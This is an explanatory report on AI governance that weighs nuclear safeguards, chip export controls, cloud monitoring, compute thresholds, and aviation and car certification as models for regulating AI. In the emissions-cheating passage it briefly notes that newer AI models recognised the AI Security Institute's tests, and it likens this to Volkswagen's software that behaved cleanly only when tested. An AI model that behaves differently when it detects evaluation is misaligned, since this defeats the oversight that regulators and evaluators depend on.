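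Algorithms are hard to control, but so were nuclear secrets. Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Control of nuclear weapons survived the spread of knowledge because a country with the designs still needed the nuclear material. Similarly, people who read published AI methods still need the chips.

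Model weights have no nuclear counterpart, because producing them takes scarce equipment, as enriching uranium does, but copying them takes almost none. Controls on chips are therefore much weaker once the weights are outside the developer's control.

### Who has proposed an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested both kinds of nuclear model for AI. Klyman and Piliero report that he proposed an NRC for AI, while the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman and OpenAI colleagues had also called for an international agency on the IAEA's scale. In February 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* quoted him saying the world "may need something like the IAEA" that could respond quickly to changing circumstances.

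Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, held up the IAEA as an example in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. But by July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he was proposing a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan with Altman's "IAEA for AI", a US-led international forum that would certify countries, and with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for a federal agency.

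Altman's forum would differ from the IAEA in what it examines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes a body that certifies jurisdictions from one that monitors particular companies and computing clusters and may inspect them itself. The paper favours the second, which is closer to what the IAEA does. A body that certified jurisdictions would be less intrusive, but it would depend on each government to inspect its own companies, which are the ones that government has most reason to protect.

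The same paper answers three common criticisms of the analogy: that countries disagree about the risks of AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. It accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that developing one takes very expensive equipment and energy. It also notes that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful. About 92% of the UN's members now belong to the agency. Its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, but grew over decades into an intrusive system. A new AI body could also start small, although the IAEA had decades to grow and AI is changing much faster.

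Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three company heads want the United States in charge. The nuclear precedent for American leadership is discouraging. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One of the studies that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. China could easily see a US-led AI agency as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

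The US government does not want such an agency either. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on AI safety standards.

### The case against the analogy

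AI Frontiers gives three reasons why the comparison with nuclear technology fails. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI also has no input that a supplier can reliably withhold from others. Finally, AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

The essay's second reason matters most for access. The essay concedes that computing power is the closest match to plutonium and that very few companies make the most advanced chips. But it argues that their lead is temporary, that smugglers have already evaded tight controls, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the most advanced chips will not prevent those uses.

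Better algorithms can make a compute threshold out of date. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training, and each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. These figures could serve as AI's rough equivalents of a significant quantity and a conversion time. If better methods then cut the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, the hundredfold saving in Ansari's illustration, the developer could finish in the same 96 days with 300 chips, and inspectors looking for 30,000 would probably miss them. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, so the IAEA can use the same 8 kg year after year. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its figure, and would often learn that it was out of date only after somebody had developed the ability with less compute.

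*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly concludes that the IAEA's authority rests on quantities inspectors can measure, and that AI capabilities themselves have no equivalent. A proposal that ignores this difference would copy the institution without the knowledge it needs to work.

Klyman and Piliero put more weight on the lack of a clear line between peaceful and military use. The same system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and inspectors have no measure comparable to enrichment for telling the two uses apart. They also stress the role of private companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. That makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons, but perhaps not by as much as one might infer from those figures, because only a few of the companies work at the frontier and governments routinely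 regulate private companies. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit behaviour than technology. Their examples include the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted what warships did near each other but did not limit which ships either navy could build.

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) accepts regulation of how people use AI within a country but thinks that no agency could control AI development worldwide. He ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect because they require large plants and leave radioactive traces. Biological weapons are harder, though a maker may have to order recognisable DNA sequences or run large trials. AI is the hardest, because a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather, and anyone with "a credit card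 and a cloud account" can begin.

Koonin is right about small models but overstates the case for the largest. His example is a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster. Nobody could fit the chips for a leading developer's training run in a bedroom or power them unnoticed. Training may also be easier to tell apart from other computing than he suggests. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, cites early results in which patterns of electricity use helped to make that distinction. Those results still need testing in working data centres, where an operator might try to disguise the pattern.

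His other objections are harder to answer. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons gave up a means of mass destruction, but a country that restrained AI would also give up better diagnoses, new medicines and military strength. He expects governments to keep such an agreement only while they give up little by doing so. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, arguing that the real contest is over industrial inputs. But chips are an industrial input that inspectors can count, so this argument partly supports the case for nuclear-style controls.

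### What the research on the analogy found

Hatz offers the broadest survey of this argument. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and added items from the reference lists. The 43 studies she included all examine a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

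Researchers often discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of the analyses Hatz reviewed also stress its limits, and many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake. Verification is the main difficulty. Mauricio Baker, in a study of nuclear arms control, argues that focusing on chips and developing methods in advance could reduce the problem to a size inspectors have handled before. Girish Sastry and colleagues support controls on computing but point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

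Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and warnings from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is partly persuasive, but her selection of studies favours it, because people who write a whole study of nuclear lessons for AI usually already believe such lessons exist. It also answers a different question from the one the critics ask, since the Baruch Plan can teach a negotiator something about fairness even if an AI inspector has no physical material to measure.

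### What inspectors could check in AI

The most useful thing to borrow from nuclear safeguards is probably the structure of a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's two tests, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A government might declare its large data centres, the number of advanced chips in each and the work they do. To check that this is correct, inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and compare the records with the manufacturer's sales, much as nuclear inspectors compare what one plant shipped with what another received. Checking completeness would be harder, as it is with uranium. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites through electricity use, satellite images and chips missing from the sales records.

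*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies three things a verification system could confirm: where computing power is located, that a known data centre is not being used for a large training run, and that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Locating computing power most closely resembles nuclear accounting. Checking for large training runs depends on there being limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China impose such limits. Nuclear inspectors have less experience to offer in checking safety test results, because this involves verifying evidence rather than material.

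Nuclear practice also offers lessons about who should carry out inspections. Companies will not want a rival's government inspecting their data centres. The Lowy Institute article suggests using inspectors from countries such as Australia, which has no leading AI developer to favour and no frontier programme that would benefit from stolen secrets. It acknowledges that Beijing might not regard a close American ally as neutral.

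Graded security can also be applied to AI. The treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material puts 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium in its strictest category and smaller amounts in lower ones. Governments could require the strongest protection for the weights of the most capable models and much less for older ones. They would need to revise the grades regularly, because an exceptional model may be ordinary a year later.

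Counting does not work for the weights themselves. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, and a careful inspector has a chance of noticing. But someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so an inspector could find every declared copy in place, with every seal intact, and still not know how many others exist.

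## Controls on chips, cloud computing and training runs

Governments already restrict sales of the chips that train and run AI models, and some have attached legal duties to large training runs. They can act at five links in the supply chain, which differ in how many companies are involved and how much outsiders can observe.

| Link | Who controls it | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML and a few other suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Most sales, because the machines are large, few and in need of regular servicing |
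| Advanced chips | NVIDIA and a few other designers, and TSMC, which makes most of the chips | First sales and customs records, but resold chips are easy to lose track of |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers and specialist operators | Buildings, power lines and cooling, but not what the chips are working on |
| Cloud services | The companies that rent out computing time | Accounts, payments and hours used, though only the provider has these records |
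| Large training runs | The developer, on its own chips or rented ones | Thousands of linked chips, busy for weeks or months |

### Machines and chips

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its advanced machines. The United States also applies its own export rules to some foreign goods made with American technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has tightened these rules in stages since October 2022. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them to more chip-making equipment and some of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. BIS said it wanted to impair certain countries' ability to make advanced chips.

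Controls on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect, because the machines a country has already bought keep working. A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a factory abroad to make it. US rules therefore presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

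Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to China and other countries subject to a US arms embargo. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that they also need one if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in such a country, wherever the buyer operates. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS believes chips are unusually likely to be passed on. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

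BIS grants some licences for China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of chips such as NVIDIA's H200. The conditions require buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised remote users. They also limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If NVIDIA shipped a million of a chip to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. At the working speed assumed in the previous section, 30,000 chips are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, so this cap does more to protect American buyers' supply than to limit Chinese training.

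Many chips also reach China without a licence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times more than those Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination, so Taiwan counts a server that travels through Malaysia as an export to Malaysia.

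Some of those servers contain ordinary processors that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many contain AI chips because the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. This is good evidence that expensive AI servers are taking the indirect route, but the price doesn't show whether the seller had a licence. The total of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to check because it also uses private data that the authors' firm sells to subscribers.

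The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the listing may still let Megaspeed buy weaker chips. Officials also usually learn which companies to list only after the chips have moved.

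### Controls built into chips

The proposed Chip Security Act would, within a year of becoming law, require exported chips to carry a means of checking where they are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits" and location signals (quoted in Rehman, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a smuggler could hide evidence before a scheduled audit, and argues for random inspections like those at nuclear sites.

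A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which only that chip could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. This check would reveal that a chip had moved from Brazil to China, but not that a company in China was using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

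The industry disagrees about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could carry out such checks (relayed in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Lawmakers considered adding this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. The House text released on 8 December contains three chip measures, which the House had not yet voted on (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

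Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes caps on the number of operations, chips that need a fresh licence to keep working, and chips that can connect only to a fixed set of others, so that nobody can assemble them into a larger cluster. By the paper's own account, some of its mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use. Even a finished design would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

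### Data centres and remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could often rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which BIS repeated in 2014. BIS held that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, because the machine stays where it is.

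The new rule narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Operators who start serving such customers later also need a licence. Those already serving them when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get one or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions".

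BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At a realistic working speed, these would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore applies to customers well before they could train a leading model in a reasonable time. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across several sites.

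Nanos and colleagues say the rule has already affected trade. They cite reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

Some gaps remain. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer may hide its parent behind other companies. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody has to check that an exempt customer uses the chips as declared. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The rule's controls on exports and transfers abroad do not apply to chips that a company buys and keeps in America.

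### Know-your-customer duties for cloud companies

Banks have to check who their customers are, partly to catch money launderers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreign training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. The chip rule of November 2026 requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but only to identify companies from embargoed countries.

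Heim and other researchers later described four roles for a cloud provider: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for 104 days, the provider protects the chips and the developer's weights from theft. It also records the developer's identity and usage, about 25 million chip-hours. It can then verify a claim about the size of the training run. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the total cannot exceed 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer kept any promise to stay below 10^26 FLOP on these chips. The provider can enforce the rules by cutting off a developer that breaks them.

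The provider can do all this from billing records, without reading the developer's data. The loss of privacy in training is therefore modest, but the records still reveal a company's research plans, and several large cloud providers develop competing models. Ansari argues that the privacy objection is much stronger for inference, because checks on individual requests expose what users are asking. Privacy laws have not kept up with what providers can monitor.

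Feasibility also depends on whether the customer is training a model or using one. Few customers do large training runs, and they sign long contracts for a lot of equipment. Using a model, or inference, involves huge numbers of small requests, many of which come from other programs. A determined developer could divide its work among several providers, none of which would have the whole record, so providers would have to pool information. A developer that owns its data centres would be checking itself, and a person who runs a small downloaded model at home has no cloud provider.

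### Compute thresholds

A regulator that wants to single out the largest training runs needs a way to measure them. Developers estimate the computation for pre-training with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (which for this purpose means the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

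6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 10,000 rented chips in the earlier example, each running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform about 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 104 days. That total is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in US law.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the European Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. He expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials cannot evaluate every model and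 need some way to choose which ones to examine.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold for training runs in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of models above the threshold to publish a report on each new model before deploying it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have duties in Europe but none under the Californian law.

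The formula gives only an estimate, and it leaves out post-training, which SB 53 counts. N includes only the weights that the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small part of the total. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

### Why use is harder to catch than training

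Generating text takes only the first part of the calculation, about 2N FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the same 400-billion-parameter model. A very hard task, such as searching a large program for security flaws, might take 10 million tokens of reasoning and attempts. That is 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training run. The model could do about 4.5 million such tasks before they used as much computation as its training.

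The training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and somebody has to buy or rent them, house them and power them. Eight chips could in principle do the arithmetic for the hard task in about 42 minutes, though real systems generate text less efficiently. Inference as a whole is easy to notice, since a popular chatbot needs entire data centres. But an outsider cannot pick out one dangerous task among millions of ordinary ones, because they use similar amounts of electricity and chip time.

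The November rule counts computing capacity, so it limits some large-scale use as well as training. But even 750 H100s, just under the limit, could in principle complete about 3,200 of these tasks a day. Compute controls therefore have little effect on a group that needs a few hundred good answers, though they can make it harder for a foreign company to serve millions of customers.

### Whether thresholds are losing their force

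Thresholds are based on the assumption that more training computation produces a more dangerous model. Caputo argued in January 2025 that this assumption was weakening. Developers were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, while models that reason at length before answering were improving quickly. He warned that if ability no longer depends mainly on pre-training, more companies will reach the frontier by more routes, and regulators will no longer be able to rely on a short list of developers. He proposed more transparency and monitoring of other inputs, including data and the computing power used for inference.

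Part of the shift he described is still training, so a law that counts reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, will include that computation. Gains from inference are harder to cover, and Ansari found that neither the European nor the American threshold attaches any duty to inference. He also cites research on how developers can stay under a threshold, broadly by building on existing models or by moving computation from training to use. Both are common engineering practices, so a model below the threshold is not in itself a sign of evasion.

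Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that small developers will eventually come close to the leaders even without such methods. They imagine a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold each year and a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit as chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and algorithms 2.8 times more efficient. The model's error in predicting the next token, L, falls as effective computation, C, rises:

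L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of computation removes. If both developers begin with 10^20 FLOP, the gap between their errors grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is then spending about 340,000 times as much. The gap shrinks because each tenfold increase in computation removes less error than the one before, while the meek developer keeps gaining from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

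A small gap in prediction error may still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps that must all go right, which make up most of the work agents do. They also doubt that their result applies to competitive settings, or to models that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate themselves instead of a fixed body of human text. Leading developers now use those methods heavily, so the argument is weakest for the newest models.

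Their data are also mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best have been catching up with the best models at any price. But when the researchers compared models by size, as a rough proxy for training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The evidence that people can cheaply use a nearly leading model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can cheaply train one. Cheap use alone may be a problem for regulators, since a person who wants to misuse a model rarely needs to have trained it.

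Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits and treat the number as a first filter. Ansari calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot show a regulator how people will use a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends them because they are objective and apply before a dangerous ability appears. A developer can estimate training compute (6ND) from its plans and notify a regulator months before the model exists, when its abilities cannot yet be tested. Thresholds also spare small firms and most researchers, who use far less than 10^25 FLOP.

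Compute thresholds need regular adjustment as algorithms improve. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier ones on broad tests with less computation. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, developers could match a 10^25 FLOP model three years later with about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. On their figures for the price of computing, the cost of training a model that capable would fall from $100 million to under $2 million. Regulators who lower the threshold to keep up will have to supervise universities and small companies as well as the few large developers it was meant to single out.

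## Certification of aircraft and cars, and technical standards for AI

Chip controls and compute thresholds apply mostly before anyone knows what a model will do. Aircraft and car regulators deal with a finished product that people are about to travel in. They have decades of experience with complicated machines that depend on software, and crashes of large airliners have become very rare.

### How regulators approve an aircraft

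An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides which rules apply, reviews the manufacturer's analyses and observes ground and flight tests. The FAA estimates that this takes five to nine years for a new type. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build aircraft that match the approved design, and each aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.

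The airline needs an operating certificate, which covers maintenance and training, among other things. Its pilots need licences, with a separate rating for each type of airliner they fly. The regulator can therefore approve a design without trusting everyone who might want to use it.

Supervision continues as long as the aircraft flies. If a type develops a dangerous fault, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every affected aircraft. Regulators learn about many faults and near misses from the people involved. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system that receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

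### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require failures with more severe consequences to be rarer. Severity also determines how strictly engineers must develop the software involved, under an industry standard called DO-178C.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
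| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gives 10^−7 ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per hour for each. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, any one of these failures would happen about once in 333 years.

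Engineers calculate an aircraft system's failure rate from parts they can test, rather than flying a prototype for a billion hours to check it. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same faulty program will fail together.

DO-178C therefore concentrates on how engineers write and check the program. They must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, testers must show that changing only the height switches the warning on or off, and that changing only the position of the wheels does too. For 30 of the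 71 objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must verify it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) treats this documentation and outside validation as an example for AI developers, and argues that they have helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable. The technical tests, however, are a poor fit for language models. No single weight corresponds to a written requirement, and a model runs nearly the same calculations on every input, so one test can run almost all the code and still reveal almost nothing about the model's next answer.

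### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have the staff to check every detail of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the MAX in 2017 as a new version of a type it had first approved in 1967.

The 737 MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA specialists who needed to know did not learn of the change. Boeing also rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation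 Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

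An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, because developers know how they trained a model and employ many of the people who can test it. Some delegation may be unavoidable. But the regulator should at least decide for itself how serious each failure could be, because Boeing's rating of MCAS affected how closely everyone else examined it. Approving a changed product as a version of an old one is also riskier in AI, where developers release new versions every few months.

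### Two systems for cars

In Europe and many other countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs approval before selling a new type of car. A technical service tests sample vehicles, a national authority grants the approval, and other participating countries accept it. The authority also checks that later cars match the samples.

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of the cars and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the fix as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit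 a garage.

Approval before sale can keep a bad design off the road only if the test reveals the flaw. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Authorities in Europe and the United States, which does check emissions before sale, had approved the cars. The deception was discovered after researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads. AISI has a similar concern about the newer AI models that recognised its tests, although nobody is known to have programmed those models to deceive.

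Carmakers also follow ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a car's electronics. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (1 to 3, with 3 for faults that drivers can hardly control). They can then add up the scores: a total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, D, and each point fewer lowers it by one class, down to A at 7. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If nearly all drivers could easily correct the fault, controllability would score 1 and the total would be 8, which is class B.

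The developer of a general-purpose model could not fill in this form, because exposure and controllability depend on what people do with the model. ISO 26262 is also designed for malfunctions, whereas a model that gives bad medical advice is usually running as its developer built it. A newer standard, ISO 21448, is closer to the problem because it covers cases in which nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as a working camera whose software does not recognise a white lorry against a bright sky.

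### Operating domains and updates

The engineering association SAE International divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives itself under set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
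| 4 | Drives itself under set conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The set conditions, called the car's operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed the system. The first UN regulation for level 3 cars, adopted in 2020, allowed them to drive themselves only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car has to detect when it is about to leave this domain and prompt the driver to take over.

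The SAE levels, like the autonomy levels for AI agents, describe how a person and a machine divide the work, and they are a poor guide to the machine's ability. A level 4 shuttle on one fixed route may be much simpler than a level 2 car that works on most roads.

A car's software can change after approval. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires manufacturers to record which software version each car has and to assess every update before sending it out. If an update affects something the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. If an update fails to install, the car must return to its previous version or to a safe state.

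### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p.

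Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of American roads, estimating it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

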